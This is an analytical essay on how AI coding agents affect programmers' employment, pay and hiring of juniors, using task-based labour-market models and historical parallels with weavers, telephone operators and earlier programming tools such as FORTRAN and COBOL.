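Other economists still held that computers change the demand for labour but stopped ranking workers on a single scale of skill. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and make people more valuable in non-routine work, such as solving unfamiliar problems and complex communication. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, explain the underlying distinction between a task, which is a piece of work that produces something, and a skill, which is a worker's ability to perform tasks.

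Education is a poor guide to which tasks a computer can do. A clerk who reconciles bank statements may have more schooling than a cleaner, but a programmer can write rules for the clerk's work much more easily than for the cleaner's. The tasks in a job can also change while its title stays the same. In an early version of the same study, Autor and colleagues attributed more than half of computers' effect on demand for educated workers to changes in the mix of tasks within occupations.

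Programmers benefited from this kind of automation. Every clerical task that an employer wanted to computerise created work for them, because somebody had to write down the rules for it.

AI coding tools don't fit the old boundary between routine and non-routine tasks. Routine programming starts from a clear specification, but it isn't routine in Autor and colleagues' sense, because nobody has written out the rules for turning a specification into good code. Language models learned to do it from examples. The task theory can accommodate this by adding coding to the list of tasks a machine can do, but it then loses much of its value as a forecast, because whether a task follows explicit rules no longer predicts whether it will be automated next.

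Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's version of the theory separates three effects. Displacement moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces workers' share of income. Higher productivity makes the product cheaper and raises demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks can also give people work.

Suppose people do all ten of a software team's tasks, and each task earns an equal share of the income. If agents take over three, the staff's share falls to 70 per cent, so the software has to bring in 43 per cent more for them to earn as much in total as before. If the team also adds two tasks that only people can do, such as setting rules for the agents and investigating their failures, people do nine tasks out of twelve, and the software has to bring in only 33 per cent more. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe automation in such models as "first-order bad, second-order okay" because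 the loss from displacement is certain, while the gains depend on customers and on new work.

According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work*, 18 per cent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs of a kind introduced since 1970. Such new work tends to pay more, because few people have the expertise it needs. Programmers can't rely on new work as much as earlier workers did, since AI agents may learn the new tasks too. Checking AI-written code became a major task only recently, and Anthropic has already automated part of it.

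### Education, seniority or type of task?

AI doesn't consistently favor more educated workers. Across the economy, it can do more of the work in jobs that need a degree, so it may reduce demand for graduates relative to other workers. But within programming, the firms that adopted Copilot because of a contract review recruited more engineers with postgraduate degrees.

Seniority fits the hiring data better, since the clearest losses have been among juniors. But exposure to AI can't fully explain those losses. Wang and colleagues studied American job advertisements and found that senior jobs contain more work that AI can speed up than junior jobs do. If exposure were the only cause, senior staff should have been affected first.

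The type of task explains more than seniority does, because Copilot reduced junior hiring only in code-heavy roles. If seniority matters mainly because juniors do more routine coding, a senior programmer who mostly implements other people's designs is also at risk. Raymond and Dillon's estimates for experienced engineers are too imprecise to test that.

### Do beginners or experts gain more?

Findings from productivity studies seem to conflict on who benefits from AI. In Cui and colleagues' three field experiments on autocomplete, less experienced developers gained more. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in public GitHub projects and found that more experienced developers gained more.

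One study tracked how each American developer's output changed from quarter to quarter as their use of AI changed. Going from no AI to the average level at the end of 2024, when AI wrote 29 per cent of functions, was associated with 3.6 per cent more commits. Senior developers accounted for the entire gain, with a rise of 6.2 per cent, while early-career developers showed no significant change. Yet newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for the most experienced users. Senior developers were also the ones who used AI to start working with unfamiliar libraries.

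Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes faster. This could reconcile the findings. Suppose a beginner takes ten hours to write a feature and an expert takes four. With AI, the writing takes five hours and three, so the beginner saves 50 per cent of the time and the expert 25 per cent. But if the beginner then spends five hours finding faults in the AI's code, and the expert half an hour, the beginner finishes no more features than before and the expert finishes 14 per cent more.

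The setting probably matters too. At a company, colleagues usually give a junior developer a defined task and check the result, so they supply much of the judgement the junior lacks. Open-source contributors more often have to choose their own work.

The GitHub result doesn't prove that beginners gain nothing. The classifier's mistakes tend to make the estimated gains too small, and a newcomer to GitHub may be an experienced programmer. The data also end before coding agents spread. Demirer and colleagues later found that agents gave the largest percentage gains to the least active developers, although less active developers aren't necessarily less experienced.

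Even a large gain in productivity may not help beginners in the job market. A standard extension of Katz and Murphy's relation allows each group's productivity to change. If the number of workers in each group stays the same, the pay of experts relative to beginners changes in proportion to

(experts' productivity ÷ beginners' productivity)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The table shows what happens if AI raises beginners' productivity by 50 per cent and experts' by 20 per cent.

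| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Experts' pay relative to beginners' |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +25% |
| 1.41 | −6% |
| 2.9 | −14% |

If beginners and experts are hard to substitute for each other, beginners produce more of something that is useful only once experts have done their part, so its price falls and experts gain. If they are easy to substitute, employers want more of the workers whose productivity has risen most. Katz and Murphy's results imply an elasticity of substitution of 2.9 between older and younger American men, though their model explained the pay gap between those groups poorly in the 1980s.

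If junior and senior programmers could substitute for each other as easily as junior and senior workers do among American men in general, larger productivity gains for beginners should have made firms keener to hire them. Firms that adopted Copilot instead became less keen to hire beginners. Junior and senior programmers may be unusually hard to substitute for each other. More likely, AI made each junior more productive but also took over the tasks that firms used to hire juniors for.

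### What is left of the job?

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) builds a model around the work that remains after automation. In the model, expertise is the ability to perform a particular task, and it raises pay only if few people have it. Their 2024 lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise*, contrasts crossing guards, whose median pay was $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earned $137,380. Both direct traffic, but most adults could quickly learn to be a crossing guard.

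The model has two main assumptions. The first is that someone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse. The second is that each worker has to do all the tasks that remain in the job, so the hardest one determines who can enter. Automating the easier tasks therefore raises pay and lowers employment relative to other occupations, while automating the hardest tasks has the opposite effects.

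Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations, using official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They treated a task as more expert if its description used rarer and more specialised words. Pay and employment moved as the model predicts. Accounting clerks, for example, lost mainly their easier tasks. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks. Their number nearly tripled, and their pay fell by 13 per cent.

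Autor and Thompson note that the word-based score underrates technical work that people describe in ordinary words such as "test" and "develop", which is how people often describe programming. Their model also assumes that demand for each occupation's output is elastic. They accept that a job like accounting clerk might instead shrink because customers don't want much more of what it produces.

Applied to programming, the model gives two very different predictions.

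| | AI takes the easier tasks | AI takes the harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI does | Simple tests and code for a clear specification | System design, difficult faults, security review |
| Work left for people | Designing, reviewing, deciding what to build | Describing what they want, trying out the result, talking to customers |
| Who can do the job | Mostly experienced programmers | Many people who never learned to program |
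| Pay relative to other jobs | Rises | Falls |
| Employment relative to other jobs | Falls | Rises |

Programmers most fear a third case, in which pay and employment both fall. That would require a fall in demand for their work, not only a change in the expertise it needs. AI could reduce demand by taking over so many tasks that little is left for people. Autor and Thompson separately found that occupations that lose tasks tend to shrink, whatever the level of expertise involved.

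The evidence so far mostly fits the first case. Coder employment has grown more slowly, firms have become choosier about experienced engineers, and pay has held up. But pay hasn't risen much, so expertise may not have become much scarcer.

There are also signs of the second case. Many of the people publishing new apps have little or no coding experience, and programmers can now move more easily into one another's specialisms. *Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) followed 5,838 GitHub developers and compared those who had started using Claude Code with those who hadn't yet. Adopters used 0.83 more programming languages a month and contributed to 1.5 more projects. Some may have adopted the tool because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language, which would exaggerate the effect. But if the finding holds, knowing a particular language protects specialists from competition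 less than it used to.

Both cases can occur at once because a task may be the hardest part of one job and the easiest part of another. Coding is the most expert task of computer programmers, as official statistics define them, but the easier part of the job for many software developers. The model therefore predicts lower pay and more jobs for programmers, and higher pay and fewer jobs for developers, relative to other occupations. Employment has instead fallen sharply among programmers and risen slightly among developers. Changes of job title may explain some of this. Programmers also have little left to do once an agent writes the code, so the loss of tasks probably reduces their employment more than any easier entry into the occupation raises it.

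The model also implies that steady or rising pay is weak evidence that pay will hold up. As automation moves up to harder tasks, experts' pay keeps rising because each expert produces more. Once the hardest task in the job is automated, their pay drops at once to the level of work that anyone can do. In reality the drop would be less abrupt, because AI masters hard tasks unevenly and companies still need people to catch its failures. But programmers could benefit from AI for several years and still lose most of their pay advantage once it became reliable at design and review.

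## What happened when other skilled work was mechanised?

The results varied widely. Hand-loom weavers' pay collapsed in the early nineteenth century, yet the cloth factories that replaced them kept adding jobs for generations. Automatic switching ended many American telephone operators' careers, but the young women who would otherwise have become operators mostly found other work. Programmers have been through several rounds of automation, and so far demand for software has always eventually grown faster than the tools saved labour.

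### Hand-loom weavers

Making cotton cloth means spinning raw cotton into yarn and then weaving the yarn into cloth. Machines took over spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours around 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). The earnings of women who spun at home fell from 12 pence a day in 1770 to 5 pence by 1795, according to *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions* (Allen, 2016). Most of these women lived in the countryside and had no other paid work to turn to.

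Weavers did very well at first. Nobody had a good weaving machine yet, so hand weavers were needed to turn the new supply of cheap yarn into cloth, and their number rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. In the best years a weaver supposedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Allen argues that this boom led to their ruin, because high pay gave inventors a reason to build a machine that would replace the weavers. Edmund Cartwright spent decades and his fortune trying to build one, but in Allen's account the power loom became good enough to compete with hand weavers only in the 1820s.

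The table uses figures collected by Acemoglu and Johnson. There were 240 old pence in a pound.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Their weekly pay, in pence | Power looms in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | hardly any |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 75 | at least 100,000 |

Cheaper cloth hurt weavers because merchants paid them by the piece. Suppose a length of cloth takes a week to weave and sells for 30 shillings, of which 10 pay for the yarn and 20 go to the weaver. A factory then weaves the same cloth for 8 shillings and sells it for 18. The hand weaver still needs a week to make it, but nobody will pay more than 8 shillings for that work. Working twice the hours brings in 16 shillings, but the extra cloth pushes the price down further. By the 1830s, people believed that weavers were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

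The dates in the table suggest that power looms did not cause the whole collapse in weavers' pay. Pay had already fallen by 59 per cent by 1820, when there were only about 14,000 power looms. Even if each loom produced as much as three hand weavers, together they made only about 15 per cent of the cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson link the fall in pay before 1820 to the spread of power looms in the 1810s, but Allen's dating of the machine suggests that something else caused much of that fall.

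The most likely reason weavers' pay first fell is that the trade was easy to enter. Plain weaving was quick to learn, cost little to start and fitted around family life, so many people took it up while it paid well. They kept joining after pay fell, and the number of weavers grew by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820. Wartime disruption to trade and the return of soldiers looking for work after the peace of 1815 probably made the crowding worse. The power loom then kept pay from recovering.

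Few hand-loom weavers left the trade, even after factory workers began to earn more. Some disliked factory discipline, but the larger problem was a lack of other jobs. Machines already did most of the spinning, employers in the new weaving sheds preferred women and children, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to take in 200,000 people. Some workers in other trades did much better. Allen finds that building labourers in Lancashire earned about a quarter more than hand-loom weavers in 1770 but three times as much by 1840.

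The effect on quality is less clear. Early power looms were best at plain, coarse cloth, and hand weavers kept their work longest in fine and patterned fabrics. Cloth became much cheaper, and there is no sign that its quality generally declined. This case therefore matches the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis on entry, prices and pay, but not on quality.

### Power-loom weavers

The factories initially offered few jobs and poor pay. Only about 11,000 people worked in factory weaving in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson find that cotton factory workers' real pay hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850, although the machines kept improving and many owners grew rich. They blame this partly on workers' lack of power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire people who had quit each other's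 mills.

Acemoglu and Johnson also describe the move to factories as deskilling, because women and children replaced experienced men. James Bessen disagrees, at least about the American mills he studied. In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, he uses records of individual weavers to show that they learned a great deal on the job. The power loom eliminated some tasks and the skills they needed, but it made skill more valuable in the remaining tasks. For example, a loom stopped when a thread broke, so a weaver who could fix it quickly could look after more looms at once. As the mills automated more tasks, weavers' skill increased.

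*More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) attributes much of the labour saved in nineteenth-century weaving to what weavers learned rather than to new inventions. This may help explain why pay took so long to rise. New recruits had little to bargain with, and experience in one mill was worth more elsewhere only once other mills used similar machines and wanted trained workers. Slow learning and weak bargaining power could both have delayed the rise in pay, and the evidence here can't show which mattered more.

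Employment grew for much longer than pay took to recover. American cotton workers' output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019). Leaving foreign trade aside, the industry therefore needed more than three times as much labour. Employment fell sharply only in the twentieth century. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused part of that decline.

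Bessen explains the rise and fall with a simple model of demand. People have many possible uses for cloth, some more valuable than others, and they buy enough for every use worth more than the price. A first shirt is worth a lot, while curtains are worth buying only if cloth is cheap. Suppose the values of these uses are spread evenly between 0 and 20 shillings, and the price halves each time productivity doubles.

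| Price, in shillings | Share of uses worth buying cloth for | Jobs (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20% | 100 |
| 8 | 60% | 150 |
| 4 | 80% | 100 |
| 2 | 90% | 56 |

When the price first halves, sales triple, so the industry needs 50% more workers. When it halves again, sales rise by only a third, and a third of the jobs disappear. In this example the elasticity of demand falls from 4 at a price of 16 shillings to 0.25 at a price of 4 shillings, and jobs decline once it drops below 1. Bessen proves that the same thing happens with several other common patterns of demand.

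The model shows why it is risky to judge the future of programming from its past. Productivity doubles in every row of the table after the first, so productivity figures alone can't show when jobs are about to decline. Jobs may take longer to decline in software than in cloth-making, because people keep inventing new uses for software but need only so much clothing. However, like the earlier formula for programming jobs, the model assumes that every unit of output still needs some human labour. This was true of power looms throughout the nineteenth century, but it might not be true of software.

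### Telephone operators

In 1920, about 2 per cent of American working women were telephone operators. A caller spoke to an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers had nearly 50 million possible connections, and the work grew more complicated as the network expanded. AT&T, which ran most of the network, began to install mechanical switches that callers controlled by turning a dial. Unlike the power loom in Allen's account, the dial was mainly a response to this complexity, not to high wages.

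*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares towns before and after they switched to dial telephone service with similar towns that had not yet switched. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, did not get it until 1939. The study concentrates on places with up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually switched at once. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after the switch.

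Feigenbaum and Gross traced women who were already telephone operators when their town replaced its switchboards, following them from one census to the next to find out what happened to them. Researchers usually lose track of women who changed their names when they married, so the study used family trees that people had put together on a genealogy website. It compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods and with operators in towns that still had switchboards.

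Operators over 25 fared worst. Ten years later, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than they would have been without dial service. Among operators of all ages who still had a job, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change. A government survey of 78 displaced operators, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, found that after a year 18 were back at the telephone company, 33 were working elsewhere and 27 were not working, though some of those 27 may have chosen to stop.

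The next generation did better. Young women who reached working age after their town switched were about as likely to have a job as before. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries by 0.5. The youngest more often ended up in restaurants, and the occupations of 16- to 20-year-olds paid about 2 per cent less on average. The employment estimate is imprecise enough that a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs is just within its margin of error.

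Feigenbaum and Gross think other employers found new uses for the available workers. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries locally before. New jobs replaced a smaller share of those lost in manufacturing towns and during the Great Depression, so the recovery depended on local economic conditions.

National job counts can hide changes in who does the work. The telephone industry employed more operators in 1940 (153,000) than in 1920 (135,000), although well over half of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1940. But the share who were young, white, American-born women fell from 68 to 28 per cent, and their number from about 92,000 to 42,000. In an earlier version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) explain that people still had to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. This work was harder, and the companies gave it to experienced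 operators. The pattern resembles what has happened to junior programmers, whose hiring fell while total employment held up.

Dial service had only modest effects on prices and quality, so the operators didn't lose their jobs to a much cheaper or much worse product. The change was also slow. Inventors had a working automatic system in the 1890s, but only 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940, and the last switchboards for local calls survived until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay largely to the many other activities AT&T had built around its operators. Before a town could switch, the company needed new telephones, a new numbering system and approval from regulators. Software companies have run into a smaller version of this problem, because agents produce code faster than people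 can review it.

### Programming before AI

In the 1950s, people used the phrase "automatic programming" for compilers, which let programmers write something close to algebra or English. Before compilers, programmers mostly wrote machine instructions one by one and kept track of where the computer stored each number. IBM released FORTRAN, the first widely used language of the new kind, in 1957.

The FORTRAN team reported that year that a programmer, after a one-day course, had finished a job in four hours with 47 lines of FORTRAN, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions. He guessed that coding it by hand would have taken three days, not counting the time to find mistakes. If he was right, FORTRAN made the coding about six times as fast. The team admitted that a single example chosen by a system's own creators is a poor test.

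The gain for a whole project was much smaller than the gain in coding. Willis Ware estimated in 1965 that analysis took at least half the hours. FORTRAN was already common by then, so his estimate gives only a rough idea of the limit on the gain. If a project needs 50 hours of analysis and 50 hours of coding, making the coding six times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to about 58. Programmers can then finish about 70 per cent more projects in the same time. A tool that did all the coding instantly could at most double the number of projects.

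COBOL, a language meant for business, followed in 1960. Its sponsors hoped managers would be able to read it, but it was more useful for letting the same program run on different makes of computer. A 1959 survey put the average cost of a computer installation's programs at $800,000, and the cost of rewriting them for a new machine at $600,000. A common language could save much of that $600,000.

Neither language reduced the need for programmers, because the number of computers grew so fast. The United States had roughly 5,400 computers in 1960 and 75,000 in 1970, about fourteen times as many. If each computer needed the same amount of new software and programmers had become three times as productive, there would still have been work for nearly five times as many programmers. The 1970 census counted roughly 160,000. FORTRAN also let scientists and engineers write their own programs, without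 putting the specialists out of work.

The "fourth-generation" languages of the late 1970s and 1980s were the next attempt to do without programmers. Users described the result they wanted, such as a list of every customer with an unpaid bill, and the software worked out the steps. James Martin, a well-known consultant, promoted these languages in *Application Development Without Programmers*. He argued that computers were multiplying too quickly for programmers to keep up, and he expected the new languages to be at least ten times as productive as COBOL.

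Martin was partly right. Office workers took over many simple reports and calculations, especially with spreadsheets. One of these languages, SQL, is still the standard way to get information out of a database. But programmers had to build the databases first, and personal computers created a market for software that hadn't existed before. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of American programmers rose from about 230,000 in 1980 to 565,000 in 1990.

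Offshoring, which spread around 2000, cut wage costs rather than the time programming took. Indian companies had proved themselves by fixing old programs before the year 2000, and their programmers earned a small fraction of an American salary. Routine programming moved most easily because a client could send a clear specification abroad and check what came back. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder ranked computer programmers first among American jobs that could move overseas.

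Official job counts fell as Blinder's ranking would suggest, but only for one occupation. Between 2000 and 2005, the number of American computer programmers fell from about 530,000 to 390,000. The number of software engineers, as the statistics then called developers, rose from about 640,000 to 780,000, almost exactly offsetting the loss. Some of this shift was probably relabelling. The collapse of the dot-com boom also makes it hard to say how many jobs went abroad, just as the end of the pandemic boom obscures the effect of AI today.

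Students were scared off at the time, and the number of newly declared computer science majors at American research universities roughly halved between 2000 and 2005. Demand for programmers then recovered with smartphones and online services, and those who had stayed away missed one of the best job markets of the following decade. This is a reason not to read too much into the current fall in enrolment, though demand may not recover this time.

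Demand grew faster than productivity in each of these episodes for similar reasons. The new tool or cheaper labour affected only part of the job, and the resulting programs had to be maintained. Most importantly, changes outside programming kept creating a need for software: cheaper mainframes in the 1960s, personal computers in the 1980s, and the internet and smartphones after that. Employment also kept growing through later improvements that Bessen lists, including automated testing, open-source packages and cloud computing.

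This history, which optimists often cite, doesn't show that cheaper programming caused the growth in demand, and neither do Bessen's recent figures. If most of the growth came from cheaper and more widespread computers, programmers can't count on cheaper code alone to repeat it. Most people who could use software already own a computer or a phone, so more of the new demand would have to come from new uses.

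### How AI coding compares

The table lists the main effects in each case. Its entries for pay and quality in programming before AI are the least certain, because the tools and the work changed at the same time.

| | Hand-loom weavers | Power-loom weavers | Telephone operators | Programming before AI | AI coding so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks that went** | Weaving by hand | Moving the shuttle, then other steps | Connecting local calls | Writing machine instructions; simple reports; some work sent abroad | Most coding at some firms, and part of testing and review |
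| **Jobs** | Grew until about 1820, then nearly all disappeared | Grew for about a century, then collapsed | Fell sharply in each town, more slowly nationally | Grew strongly, apart from a pause after 2000 | Still growing slowly in early 2026 |
| **Pay** | Fell by more than half in 14 years | Hardly rose in Britain for 30 years | Lower for many who had to move | Stayed high | Roughly steady for employees |
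| **New entrants** | Kept arriving as pay fell | Mostly women and children | Found other jobs, some worse paid | Many, except after 2000 | Fewer junior hires and fewer students |
| **Product** | Much cheaper | Much cheaper | Little change in price or quality | More ambitious software | Far more code, uncertain effect on quality |
| **Time taken** | About 40 years | Over a century | About 60 years nationally | Several decades | Under two years at the fastest firms |

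Unlike hand-loom weavers, programmers can use the new machine themselves. Power looms were installed in factories, and a weaver at home went on producing the same amount of cloth while its price fell. English cotton spinners made this distinction in 1780, when they complained to Parliament about large patented machines but accepted the small spinning jenny because "the Jennyes are in the Hands of the Poor". A programmer can rent a coding agent for a monthly fee and produce more, which makes up for some of the fall in the price of code. That protection weakens if customers can use the same agent without a programmer.

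AI coding has also spread much faster. AT&T took about sixty years to replace its switchboards, so many operators had married, retired or moved on before their exchanges were automated. At Anthropic, Claude went from writing very little of the code to writing nearly all of it in less than two years. Most companies are slower, but mid-career programmers are still much less likely to retire before the change affects them. One advantage of a fast change is that people can see it coming. Weaving declined slowly enough to keep attracting newcomers, whereas students are already avoiding computer science.

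AI can also do a wider range of tasks than the telephone dial, which did only one. Young women who would once have become operators could become typists instead, because no machine yet did a typist's work. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that the dial affected a much smaller share of all jobs than AI could. A programmer looking for other office work today may find that AI has reduced hiring there as well.

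The most important difference may be whether any work remains that the machine can't do. With compilers, people still had to decide what a program should do, and with power looms they still had to mend broken threads, so growing demand for software and cloth meant growing demand for workers. AI agents have started to test and review their own code and to work from vague requests. If they stop there, programmers may fare like nineteenth-century factory weavers, whose numbers grew but who waited a long time for better pay. An agent that could also find out what clients and users need, and reliably catch its own mistakes, would be more like the dial telephone, which let callers make any number of local calls without an operator.
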